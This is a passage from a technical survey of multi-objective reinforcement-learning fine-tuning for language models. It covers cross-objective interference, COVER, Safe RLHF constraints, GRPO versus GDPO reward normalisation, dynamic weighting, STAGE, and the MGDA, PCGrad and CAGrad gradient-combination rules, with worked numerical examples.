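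$$\Delta r_m \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s)\big], \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(r_m,s) = w_m \mathrm{Var}(r_m) + \sum_{j\neq m} w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,r_j)$$

The covariance is taken over the model's own responses to a prompt. An objective improves if responses with a high total also tend to score well on it. In the example the covariance is −0.026, and a step with $\eta=1$ lowers accuracy from 0.550 to 0.524, almost exactly as predicted.

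The right-hand formula shows why hard objectives are vulnerable. A reward of 0 or 1 has a variance of 0.25 if the model earns it on half its responses, but only 0.02 if the model earns it on 2% of them. A hard objective's own reward therefore contributes little to its improvement, and a modest negative covariance with an easier objective can outweigh that contribution. The sign can also change during training as the model's responses change.

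### How often interference happens

Lu and Jiang call this pattern cross-objective interference. They tested for it on nine models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and six datasets. Their main experiments used MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with three rewards of 0 or 1 computed by rules:

- Accuracy: the final answer matches the reference.
- Clarity: the response shows its steps and marks its final answer.
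- Conciseness: the response is shorter than the running average of all responses generated so far in training.

They compared ten ways of combining the objectives, including an equal-weight sum, four gradient-combination rules and their own method. They recorded interference when an objective fell from its peak by more than both 15% of its range and the noise while another objective improved.

This happened in 19 of 30 runs on three small models, and accuracy was the objective that fell every time. Eighteen of those runs were on the two Qwen2.5 models, and the other was the equal-weight sum on Qwen3-1.7B. Larger models differed in the same way: accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B but rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B.

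Training on several objectives caused most of the fall. When Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on accuracy alone, it finished at 0.535, which was 0.059 below its peak. With all three objectives at equal weight, it finished at 0.359, which was 0.141 below its peak.

The conciseness reward probably makes the problem worse than a fixed length limit would. Its threshold drops as responses get shorter, so the pressure to shorten them never ends. When trained on conciseness alone, the model ended up producing two-token responses. On XSum, a summarisation dataset, the equal-weight sum cut summaries from 44 tokens to about four, and their coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054.

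The covariance rule explains only part of this. It fits IFEval, a set of instructions with checkable constraints, where the helpfulness reward had a negative covariance with the total on 42% of training prompts and helpfulness fell slightly. On MATH-500, accuracy had a negative covariance with the total on almost no training prompts, yet test accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.36. Gradient conflict doesn't explain this fall either, because the cosine similarities between the objectives' gradients were mostly non-negative.

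Lu and Jiang say the mismatch arises because the rule covers only one small step. It may also arise because the covariances come from training problems and the accuracy from test problems. With only 300 training problems, the model may have learned short answers that work on those but not on new ones.

To explain why models differ, they also study when training on the total can stall. They derive conditions under which

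$$\tfrac12\|\nabla V\|^2 \ge \mu\,(V^* - V)$$

where $V$ is the average total and $V^*$ its best value. If $\mu$ is positive, the gradient cannot vanish while the total is still below its best. The constant is larger when the model already gives the best response a high probability. However, $\mu$ is too expensive to compute for a modern language model, so this explanation is untested, and even a large $\mu$ would not stop one objective from falling as the total rises.

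### COVER: raising the weight of a neglected objective

Their remedy, COVER, adjusts the weights during training. For each objective it measures the covariance between the objective's reward and the weight that each response receives in the policy update. It keeps a moving average $\bar c_m$ of this covariance and compares it with a target $c_m^*$:

$$w_m \leftarrow w_m \exp\big(\eta_w \max(0,\; c_m^* - \bar c_m)\big)$$

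An objective below its target gets more weight. If every objective meets its target, the weights don't change and training continues with an ordinary weighted sum. The targets are in units of covariance, so they depend on the scale of each reward. All the rewards in these experiments lie between 0 and 1.

On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best setting reduced the fall in accuracy from 0.149 to 0.101 and raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435, but conciseness dropped from 0.959 to 0.859. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, COVER reduced the fall in the pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090, and conciseness again dropped. It did not prevent the collapse on XSum. Lu and Jiang accept that COVER is not a Pareto improvement, since it protects one objective at the expense of another.

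It is also unclear how much the covariance signal contributes. The best target on MATH-500 was 0.40, but the measured covariance was usually between 0.05 and 0.16. The controller therefore raised the accuracy weight at every step, from 33% of the total to 74%, which a fixed schedule could also have done. Targets within that usual range gave no benefit. The comparison with fixed weights was on IFEval, where holding the weights at COVER's averages gave lower constraint following (0.676 against COVER's 0.714) but higher helpfulness (0.764 against 0.729).

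### Safe RLHF: a limit on harm in place of a weight

An older approach spares developers from choosing a weight at all. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains a reward model $r$ on helpfulness labels and a separate cost model $c$ on harmlessness labels, where a higher cost means more harm. Developers then set a limit $d$ on the average cost. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the problem, leaving aside the KL penalty, as

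$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

Training replaces the constraint with a penalty, $\mathbb{E}[r - \lambda(c-d)]$, and adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ as it goes. It alternates between updating the policy and updating $\lambda$. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images, uses the rule

$$\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,J_C$$

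where $J_C$ is an estimate of how far the average cost exceeds the limit and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. It also divides the combined objective by $1+\lambda$. The policy is then training on a weighted sum with weight $1/(1+\lambda)$ on helpfulness and $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ on harmlessness. At $\lambda=1$ the weights are equal. If responses remain too harmful and $\lambda$ rises to 4, harmlessness gets 80% of the weight. Once the average cost is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls again.

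The reward and cost can have different scales, because $\lambda$ can adapt to the difference. But the cost needs a meaningful zero for its limit to make sense. Bradley–Terry comparisons can't provide one, so the cost model needs further information, such as labels that mark individual responses as safe or unsafe.

The constraint also applies only to the average cost, so with a limit of 0, nine responses with a cost of −1 can offset one with a cost of 9. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model will meet the limit, and replaces the constraint with a probabilistic guarantee. Other successors, described in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), constrain the whole distribution of costs or solve the constrained problem by supervised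 learning, as DPO does for the unconstrained problem.

In practice, the trained model can miss the limit. Lu and Jiang included a method with adaptive multipliers in their IFEval tests and required a conciseness score of at least 0.85, but the trained model reached 0.58.

### GRPO and GDPO: normalising rewards within a group

GRPO turns its comparison within a group of responses into a number called the advantage. For response $j$, with total reward $s_j$, it is

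$$A_j = \frac{s_j - \mathrm{mean}(s_1,\dots,s_G)}{\mathrm{std}(s_1,\dots,s_G)}$$

where $G$ is the group size. Training raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of the others. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the overall scale of the total, but it also gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses have the same correctness, a bias that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes. If one response in eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.5; if four are correct, each gets about 0.9.

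Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, argue that adding the rewards before normalising discards information. GDPO reverses the order. It normalises each reward within the group, adds the results and then normalises the sums across the whole batch, so that advantages do not grow with the number of rewards:

$$A_j = \sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\frac{r_{i,j} - \mathrm{mean}(r_{i,1},\dots,r_{i,G})}{\mathrm{std}(r_{i,1},\dots,r_{i,G})}$$

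In the smallest case, two responses are each scored on two rewards that can be 0 or 1. If the responses' totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the sample standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages under GRPO are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the gap and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same. GDPO gives ±0.71 for each reward on which the responses differ, so the advantages are ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second.

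| Totals of the two responses | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages before batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 1, each earned on a different reward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

GDPO does not help in the conflicting case, shown in the last row. With equal weights, the two normalised rewards cancel, as the two DPO losses do on a conflicting pair at the start of training.

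The more important difference is in how the methods treat scale. In the tool-calling experiments of Liu and colleagues, correctness scores run from −3 to 3 and format scores are 0 or 1. In a group of four responses that covers every combination of best or worst correctness and right or wrong format, GRPO gives a response 1.71 more advantage for having the best rather than the worst correctness, and 0.28 more for having the right format. Under GDPO, each difference is 1.73. GRPO keeps the balance set by the raw scales, while GDPO treats one standard deviation as worth the same on every reward, so any difference in importance has to be set through the weights.

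That assumption can be wrong. If a reward model scores two responses 0.50 and 0.51, GDPO treats the gap like one between 0 and 1. The 0.01 difference may be noise, particularly when the reward model is inaccurate.

For tool calling, Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 examples with four responses per prompt. They tested the models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard and averaged the results over five runs.

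| Model | Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | none | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B | GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B | none | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO did better on both measures, though the gains on the larger model were small. Scale probably also explains why GRPO failed without the standard deviation. When every response in a group has the same correctness score, ordinary GRPO divides the remaining difference in format by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges it to the same scale as any other reward difference. Without the division, that difference is at most 1, while differences in correctness can be as large as 6.

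Two other papers support normalising rewards separately. *BalCapRL* (2026), on image captioning, proves that GRPO gives the same advantage to any two reward vectors with the same weighted sum, if the rest of the group is unchanged. *LightningRL* (2026), which trades accuracy against generation speed, found that separate normalisation substantially reduced the share of response pairs with nearly equal advantages.

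The variance that GRPO divides by is the sum of all covariances between the rewards, so a few large, correlated rewards can inflate it and suppress the signal from smaller ones. *CorrGRPO* (2026) instead bases the denominator on correlations, which do not depend on scale, but leaves the total in the numerator unchanged. Developers must therefore still choose the relative scales of the rewards.

Normalising rewards does not correct for one being easier to earn than another. Liu and colleagues also trained models on maths with one reward for a correct answer and another, much easier to earn, for staying within 4,000 tokens. With a 1.5B model, both GRPO and GDPO maximised the length reward within about 100 steps while correctness dropped. With a 7B model, cutting the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers to AIME competition problems by at most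 1.3 percentage points.

Changing the length reward itself worked better than reducing its weight. When the reward counted only for correct answers, the GDPO-trained 7B model's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of over-long answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Before training, accuracy was 55.4% and 85.6% of answers were over-long. The new reward removes the incentive to give short wrong answers, which a smaller weight only weakens.

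### Adjusting the weights during training

An objective the model has already mastered doesn't need the same weight as one it is still learning. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to adjust the weights accordingly.

The hypervolume-guided method keeps the developer's weights but scales the total reward according to recent progress. After each step it tests the model on validation data and measures how much the result adds to the hypervolume of the best trade-offs found so far. It then multiplies the rewards in the next step by

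$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta \mathrm{HV})$$

where $\Delta\mathrm{HV}$ is the added hypervolume. The multiplier is 0.5 if the last step added nothing and approaches 2 if it added a lot. The hypervolume depends on the scale of each objective, so the method assumes that the scales are comparable.

This method multiplies the whole sum, so it does not change the balance between objectives. Under standard GRPO it should not change the advantages either, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any common factor. Yet Lu and colleagues report that, with GRPO and accuracy-focused weights, accuracy rose from 0.832 to 0.850 and length fell from 701 to 619 tokens. Unless their implementation departs from the standard formula, these differences may be ordinary variation between runs.

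The gradient-based method does change the balance. It computes a gradient $\nabla J_i$ for each objective's average reward and updates the weights by

$$w_i \propto w_i \exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta}{\mu} I_i\Big), \qquad I_i = \Big\langle \nabla J_i,\; \sum_k \nabla J_k \Big\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is a learning rate and $\mu$ here is a regularisation factor. An objective gains weight if its gradient is long or points the same way as the others. The algorithm then applies the new weights to the rewards and makes an ordinary policy update.

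For example, suppose two objectives have equal weights and conflicting gradients $(3,0)$ and $(-1,1)$. Their sum is $(2,1)$, so $I_1 = 6$ and $I_2 = -1$. With $\eta/\mu = 0.1$, the weights move from 0.5 each to about 0.67 and 0.33. The method gives more weight to the stronger objective and less to the one that opposes it, whereas COVER would raise the weight of an objective that was losing out. The method is also sensitive to reward scale, because doubling a reward doubles its gradient and quadruples the squared length in $I_i$. The experiments limit this problem by using rewards of 0 or 1.

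Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and compared the gradient-based method with three sets of fixed weights. The figures below are averages over each run's Pareto-optimal checkpoints. For each algorithm, they include only the fixed weights with the highest accuracy. With GRPO, the accuracy-focused weights and the gradient-based method have the same accuracy to three decimal places.

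| Algorithm | Weights | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | fixed, accuracy-focused | 0.836 | 831 | 0.948 |
| GRPO | gradient-based | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |
| REINFORCE | fixed, accuracy-focused | 0.764 | 1,375 | 0.830 |
| REINFORCE | gradient-based | 0.802 | 1,202 | 0.868 |
| RLOO | fixed, efficiency-focused | 0.830 | 824 | 0.940 |
| RLOO | gradient-based | 0.820 | 701 | 0.980 |

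REINFORCE and RLOO are simpler policy-gradient algorithms. The weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight taken from it went to accuracy, which takes longer to learn. The method also reached its best checkpoints about six steps sooner on average, out of roughly 70.

These gains depend on the model. With Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, responses became shorter but less accurate, and Lu and colleagues report limited gains. In Lu and Jiang's interference study, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached a final accuracy of 0.361 with dynamic weighting and 0.359 with equal fixed weights.

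### STAGE: adding objectives one at a time

*STAGE* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) controls when each objective enters training. A large language model, Qwen3-235B, scores every response on 15 objectives, including accuracy, creativity, candour and ethical compliance.

STAGE first trains on all the objectives for 50 steps to estimate their difficulty. An objective counts as hard if its reward improves little or fluctuates a lot. The main run then begins with the hardest objective and adds the others one by one, without dropping any. A new objective enters when, for every active objective,

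$$\Delta_t^{(i)} < \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{\tau=t-W+1}^{t} \Delta_\tau^{(i)} < \epsilon_c$$

Here $\Delta_t^{(i)}$ is the gap between the objective's average reward in the current batch and its best average so far in that stage. The first condition blocks expansion after a single bad batch, and the second blocks it after repeated smaller dips over the last $W$ batches. If the conditions never hold, a new objective enters after 100 steps. The conditions test only for stability, so an objective that stays at a low score passes.

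Within a stage, each response gets its own weights, which favour the objectives it scores worst on:

$$w_i(x,y) = \frac{\exp(1-\tilde r_i(x,y))}{\sum_{j}\exp(1-\tilde r_j(x,y))}$$

The normalised reward $\tilde r_i$ lies between 0 and 1, and the sum covers the active objectives. A response with rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 gets a total of 0.41, while one with 0.5 on both gets 0.50, so the rule mildly penalises imbalance. The rule assumes that equal scores on different objectives mean equal quality. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that mapping every score to the same range doesn't ensure this.

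They evaluated the trained models on 16 benchmark columns that were not part of training. STAGE raised the average from 32.78 to 44.81 on Qwen3-0.6B and from 52.38 to 62.93 on Llama3-8B. The best baseline on both models was PPO with a single overall score from the judge, which reached 39.32 and 57.59. A fixed equal-weight sum of the 15 scores reached 39.18 and 56.71. (The paper labels this baseline Reward Soups, although it does not average model parameters.)

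Most of STAGE's lead comes from two columns based on OR-Bench, which tests whether a model can separate toxic requests from safe ones that look risky. On Qwen3-0.6B, STAGE scored 88.95 and 63.92 on these columns, against 47.45 and 7.32 for the equal-weight sum. Over the other 14 columns, the equal-weight sum averaged 40.87 and STAGE 40.29. On Llama3-8B, STAGE still leads the best baseline by about one point when the two columns are excluded.

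STAGE achieved most of its OR-Bench gain without controlling the timing of objectives. A version with adaptive weights but without the stability conditions or the difficulty ordering scored 88.24 and 51.47 on those columns. Its overall average was 38.13, slightly below the equal-weight sum. Adding the stability conditions raised the average to 42.22, and the ordering raised it further to 44.81. These are single runs with automatic scoring, so differences of two or three points are weak evidence.

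Tong and colleagues also tested sequential training, in which each objective replaces the last. On Qwen3-0.6B, the average score fell to 6.63, far below the score before training. This suggests that it matters to keep earlier objectives active, but the baseline is crude. It split the training data by source as a stand-in for separate objectives, so the kind of prompt also changed at each stage.

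## How do gradient-combination rules choose one update from several gradients?

Gradient-combination rules start from one gradient per objective, $g_i = \nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$, whereas reward-side methods give the training algorithm a single reward and therefore a single gradient. The rules compute one vector $d$ from the $g_i$, and training takes the step $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta d$, where $\eta$ is the step size. To first order, this changes loss $i$ by $-\eta\, g_i^\top d$, so objective $i$ improves if $g_i^\top d$ is positive and gets worse if it is negative.

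The three best-known rules are MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad. MGDA, the oldest, comes from multi-objective optimisation. PCGrad and CAGrad come from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks, such as labelling the objects in a photograph and estimating how far away they are. Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026), whose *DeepMTL2R* software library includes 21 such methods, write the usual update as a weighted sum of the gradients, $d = \sum_i w_i g_i$. Ordinary weighted-sum training has the same form but keeps its weights fixed, while the rules compute new ones at every step.

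One example will serve for all three rules. Let

$$g_1 = (4,0), \qquad g_2 = (-1,1)$$

The inner product of $g_1$ and $g_2$ is −4, so the gradients conflict. Their average, $(1.5, 0.5)$, has an inner product of 6 with $g_1$ and −1 with $g_2$, so a step against it improves objective 1 and worsens objective 2. If objective 1 has weight $w$ and objective 2 has weight $1-w$, the combined gradient has an inner product of $4(5w-1)$ with $g_1$ and $2-6w$ with $g_2$. Both are positive when $w$ is between 1/5 and 1/3, so a step against the combined gradient then improves both objectives. The rules are different ways of finding a weight in or near that range.

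### MGDA: the shortest combination

Jean-Antoine Désidéri published the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) in 2012, and Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted it to deep networks. It picks the weights that make the combined vector as short as possible:

$$\min_{\lambda}\;\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n \lambda_i g_i\Big\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lambda_i \ge 0,\;\; \sum_{i=1}^n \lambda_i = 1$$

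The vectors that such weights can produce form the convex hull of the gradients. For two gradients, the hull is the line segment between their tips, and MGDA's vector $v$ is the point on that segment nearest the origin.

The shortest vector is either zero or a common descent direction. To see why, start at $v$ and move a fraction $t$ of the way towards any one gradient $g_i$. The new point is still in the hull, so it cannot be shorter than $v$:

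$$\|v + t(g_i - v)\|^2 = \|v\|^2 + 2t\,v^\top(g_i - v) + t^2\|g_i - v\|^2 \;\ge\; \|v\|^2$$

Subtracting $\|v\|^2$, dividing by $t$ and letting $t$ shrink to zero leaves $v^\top(g_i - v) \ge 0$, or

$$g_i^\top v \ge \|v\|^2 \quad \text{for every } i$$

If $v$ is nonzero, every inner product is positive, so a small enough step lowers every loss. If $v$ is zero, the gradients cancel and the point is Pareto stationary.

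The same inequality implies that MGDA improves every objective with a positive weight at the same rate. The weighted average of the inner products, $\sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i^\top v$, equals $\|v\|^2$, and no inner product is below $\|v\|^2$, so each of these objectives must have an inner product of exactly $\|v\|^2$. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove this for the language-model setting in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* and consider it a drawback, since one objective may need much more improvement than another.

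With two gradients the weight on the first has a formula:

$$\lambda_1 = \frac{(g_2 - g_1)^\top g_2}{\|g_1 - g_2\|^2}, \quad \text{clipped to lie between 0 and 1}$$

In the example, $g_2 - g_1 = (-5,1)$, so the numerator is 6, the denominator is 26 and $\lambda_1 = 3/13$. The combined vector is

$$v = \tfrac{3}{13}(4,0) + \tfrac{10}{13}(-1,1) = \big(\tfrac{2}{13}, \tfrac{10}{13}\big)$$

Its inner product with each gradient is 8/13, or about 0.62, which is also its squared length.

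For more than two objectives, Sener and Koltun use the iterative Frank–Wolfe method. It starts from equal weights, finds the gradient whose inner product with the current combination is lowest, and uses the two-vector formula to decide how much weight to move to that gradient. It repeats this until the weights stop changing. In the example, equal weights give inner products of 6 and −1, so the method moves weight to $g_2$ and reaches weights of 3/13 and 10/13 in one round.

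*Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026) formulates MGDA as finding the step $s$ that minimises the largest of the values $g_i^\top s + \tfrac12\|s\|^2$. The solution is $s = -v$, where $v$ is MGDA's vector. Among all steps of the same length, MGDA's therefore makes the smallest improvement across the objectives as large as possible.

### PCGrad: removing the opposed component

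Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed projecting conflicting gradients, or PCGrad. The rule does not solve one overall optimisation problem. It edits each gradient in turn:

1. Make a copy $\tilde g_i$ of the objective's gradient.
2. Go through the other objectives in random order. Whenever $\tilde g_i^\top g_j$ is negative, replace the copy with

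$$\tilde g_i - \frac{\tilde g_i^\top g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\, g_j$$

3. Add up the edited copies.

The replacement is the vector closest to $\tilde g_i$ that is perpendicular to $g_j$, so a step along it leaves loss $j$ unchanged to first order. Gradients that don't conflict stay as they are.

In the example, $\tilde g_1 = (4,0) + 2(-1,1) = (2,2)$ and $\tilde g_2 = (-1,1) + \tfrac14(4,0) = (0,1)$. Their sum is $(2,3)$, whose inner products with the original gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ are 8 and 1.

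With two conflicting objectives, the sum can never worsen either. The edited copy of $g_2$ is perpendicular to $g_1$, so only the copy of $g_1$ affects loss 1, and the inner product is

$$g_1^\top(\tilde g_1 + \tilde g_2) = \|g_1\|^2\,(1 - \cos^2\phi)$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the gradients. The same holds for objective 2. Here $\cos^2\phi = 1/2$, so each objective keeps half of the improvement that its own gradient would have brought (8 out of 16, and 1 out of 2).

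This guarantee fails with three or more objectives, because removing one conflict can bring back another. Take $g_1 = (4,0,0)$, $g_2 = (-1,1,0)$ and $g_3 = (-1,-2,1)$. Projecting $g_1$ against $g_2$ gives $(2,2,0)$. Projecting that against $g_3$ gives $(1,0,1)$, whose inner product with $g_2$ is −1. If PCGrad also projects $g_2$ and $g_3$ against the other gradients in numerical order, the three results sum to $(-\tfrac13, -\tfrac23, \tfrac73)$, which worsens objectives 1 and 2. A common descent direction exists, since $(1,2,6)$ has positive inner products with all three gradients.

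Quinton and Rey (2024), in *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization*, fix this with a rule called UPGrad. It replaces each gradient with the nearest vector that conflicts with none of the original gradients, then averages these vectors. With two objectives, the result is half of PCGrad's vector.

Yu and colleagues expect trouble when the gradients conflict, one is much longer than the other, and the loss surface curves sharply. A step then overshoots, improving the dominant objective less than the gradients imply and harming the other objective more. Conflict alone is not harmful in their view, because following the plain sum of the gradients is the right way to lower the total loss. They prove that one PCGrad step reaches a lower total loss than a plain step if all three conditions are strong enough and the step is large enough.

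The proof that PCGrad beats the plain sum requires a step size of at least $2/(\ell - \xi L)$. Here $L$ bounds how fast the gradient of the total loss can change, $\ell \le L$ is a lower bound on the curvature along the step, and $\xi \ge 0$ depends on the two gradients. This threshold is never below $2/L$, but Yu and colleagues' proof that PCGrad converges allows step sizes of at most $1/L$, so the two proofs never apply to the same step size.

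### CAGrad: staying close to the average

Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, also maximises the worst objective's improvement, but only among vectors near the average gradient $g_0$:

$$\max_d\; \min_i\; g_i^\top d \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|d - g_0\| \le c\,\|g_0\|$$

In CAGrad, the setting $c$ ($0 \le c < 1$) fixes the radius of a ball around the average gradient $g_0$ as a fraction of the length of $g_0$. At $c = 0$ the ball is a single point, so CAGrad is ordinary training on the average loss. If $c$ could grow without limit, the direction would approach MGDA's.

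A search over billions of coordinates would be impractical, but an equivalent problem has only one unknown per objective. Writing $g_w = \sum_i w_i g_i$ for weights that are non-negative and add up to 1, CAGrad solves

$$\min_w\; g_w^\top g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\|g_w\|, \qquad \text{then sets} \qquad d = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{g_w}{\|g_w\|}$$

The correction always has length $c\|g_0\|$ and points along the combination $g_w$. The minimum equals the inner product of $d$ with the worst objective's gradient.

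In the example with $c = 0.5$, the average has length 1.58, so the radius is 0.79. Objective 2 is the one that suffers, and the best weights put everything on it. The update is

$$d = (1.5, 0.5) + 0.79\cdot\frac{(-1,1)}{\sqrt2} \approx (0.94,\, 1.06)$$

with inner products of about 3.76 and 0.12. Objective 2 only just improves, and a slightly smaller ball would not have been enough: at $c = 0.4$ its inner product is −0.11. The edge of the region where objective 2 improves lies 0.71 from the average, so $c$ has to exceed 0.45. The required value depends on the gradients and approaches 1 as they come closer to pointing in opposite directions. No fixed $c$ below 1 can therefore guarantee a common descent direction, and Quinton and Rey accordingly list CAGrad among the rules that can conflict with an objective.

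CAGrad guarantees progress on the average loss. Every vector in the ball has a positive inner product with $g_0$, and each small enough step reduces the average loss by at least $\tfrac{\eta}{2}(1-c^2)\|g_0\|^2$. A larger $c$ protects the worst objective better but weakens this bound, by 25% at $c = 0.5$ and 81% at $c = 0.9$.

The table compares the updates. Their lengths differ, so the fourth column gives the inner products after scaling each update to length 1.

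| Rule | Combined vector | Inner products with $g_1$, $g_2$ | The same at length 1 | Objective 1's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (1.5, 0.5) | 6, −1 | 3.79, −0.63 | 0.50 |
| CAGrad, $c=0.5$ | (0.94, 1.06) | 3.76, 0.12 | 2.66, 0.08 | 0.32 |
| PCGrad | (2, 3) | 8, 1 | 2.22, 0.28 | 0.29 |
| MGDA | (0.15, 0.77) | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.78, 0.78 | 0.23 |

All three rules give objective 1 a weight between 1/5 and 1/3, so at this step a fixed weight of 0.3 would also have improved both objectives. The rules can outperform fixed weights only if the right weights change during training or are hard to find in advance. Experiments are needed to determine whether they do so in practice.

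Gradient-combination rules also take more compute, because each objective needs its own backward pass. Sener and Koltun estimate that this multiplies training time by roughly the number of objectives. Memory is less of an obstacle than it looks, because the weights depend only on the inner products between gradients. Quinton and Rey compute these without storing the full gradients, then run one ordinary backward pass on the weighted loss.

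### The bias towards small gradients

MGDA minimizes the length of the combined gradient, so it tends to give more weight to the shorter gradient. In the example, $g_1$ has length 4 and $g_2$ has length 1.41, and $g_2$ gets 77% of the weight. This happens even when the gradients agree. If $g_2$ were $(1,1)$, for example, MGDA would put all the weight on $g_2$.

The two rates of improvement are equal only in the units that the losses happen to have, so the update depends on those units. Suppose a developer multiplies the second loss by ten, so its gradient becomes $(-10,10)$. Objective 2 would then count for more in a weighted sum, but it counts for less in MGDA, where the weights become 30/37 and 7/37 and the combined vector is about $(1.35, 1.89)$. For a step of length 1, the inner product with $g_1$ rises from 0.78 to 2.32, and the inner product with the original $g_2$ falls from 0.78 to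 0.23.

A common remedy is to scale every gradient to length 1 before finding the shortest combination. The combined vector then bisects the angle between the two gradients, and multiplying a loss by ten no longer changes its direction. In the example, when the combined vector is scaled to length 1, its inner products with the original gradients become 1.53 and 0.54, in proportion to the lengths of those gradients.

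The bias is most damaging when an objective is nearly satisfied. Its gradient is then close to zero, so MGDA gives it almost all the weight and the combined vector is close to zero too. Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-DECOUPLED*, demonstrate this with two losses that share an optimum at $(0,1)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \theta_1^2 + (\theta_2-1)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_2 = 20\big[\exp\big((\|\theta\|^2-1)^2\big) - 1\big]$$

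The second loss is zero everywhere on the unit circle. Starting from $(0.8, -0.2)$, MGDA reached the circle and stalled there. The first loss was still far from its minimum, and moving along the circle would have lowered it without raising the second. Training on the equal-weight sum came within 0.01 of the optimum in 1,201 steps, and MGDA with gradients scaled to length 1 took 319.

The point where MGDA stalls is Pareto stationary, with all of $\lambda$ on the second loss, so this outcome is consistent with MGDA's theoretical guarantee. Preference training can have the same problem because the DPO gradient on a pair shrinks as the model learns to order the pair correctly. An objective the model has already learned can then slow training on those it hasn't.

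Results from image models fit this account. Quinton and Rey treated each picture in a batch of 32 as a separate objective. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, MGDA reached 32.9% test accuracy, compared with 47.7% for the plain average. They attribute the gap to vanishing gradients. To test CAGrad, Liu and colleagues trained a network on three tasks using images of indoor scenes. Compared with equal weights, MGDA cut the average error in surface orientation from 28.2 to 24.9 degrees but lowered the object-labelling score from 39.3 to 30.5.

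### Where training stops, and whose weights decide

MGDA and PCGrad are guaranteed only to reach a Pareto-stationary point, and the developer cannot choose which one. For the earlier one-parameter losses $(\theta-1)^2$ and $(\theta-3)^2$, every value from 1 to 3 is Pareto stationary. With small steps, both rules stop near 1 if training starts at 0 and near 3 if it starts at 4, so the starting point determines the compromise.

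By contrast, when $c$ is below 1, CAGrad can stop only where the average gradient $g_0$ is zero, because the ball around $g_0$ excludes the zero vector. In this case, that point is $\theta = 2$. Between 1 and 2, CAGrad keeps increasing $\theta$, which worsens the first objective, although no common descent direction exists there. On a single conflicting pair under DPO, the gradients are always exactly opposed, so MGDA and PCGrad make no update, while CAGrad follows the average gradient at $1-c$ times its usual length.

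CAGrad therefore has the same possible stopping points as ordinary training on the average loss, so any benefit must come from the path it takes to reach them. In a two-parameter test problem with a steep valley, Liu and colleagues found that ordinary training got stuck bouncing between the valley walls from two of five starting points, while CAGrad, MGDA and PCGrad all got through.

The rules also differ in whether and how a developer can weight the objectives. MGDA doesn't accept weights, and scaling up an objective's loss shifts the update away from that objective. PCGrad can use weights, because multiplying a gradient by a positive number multiplies its edited copy by the same number, but it still stops wherever two gradients are exactly opposed. In CAGrad, a weighted average of the gradients can replace $g_0$. Chen and colleagues use this change to adapt CAGrad to preference pairs.

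### Large steps and noisy gradients

The inner products predict the change in each loss only for a very small step. A longer step can raise a loss that the rule was meant to lower. How far the parameters can move before this happens depends on how much the update was predicted to improve that objective. If loss 2 in the example has a curvature of 1 in every direction, it rises once the parameters move further than 0.17 along CAGrad's vector, 0.55 along PCGrad's or 1.57 along MGDA's. CAGrad's limit is small because its vector barely improves objective 2.

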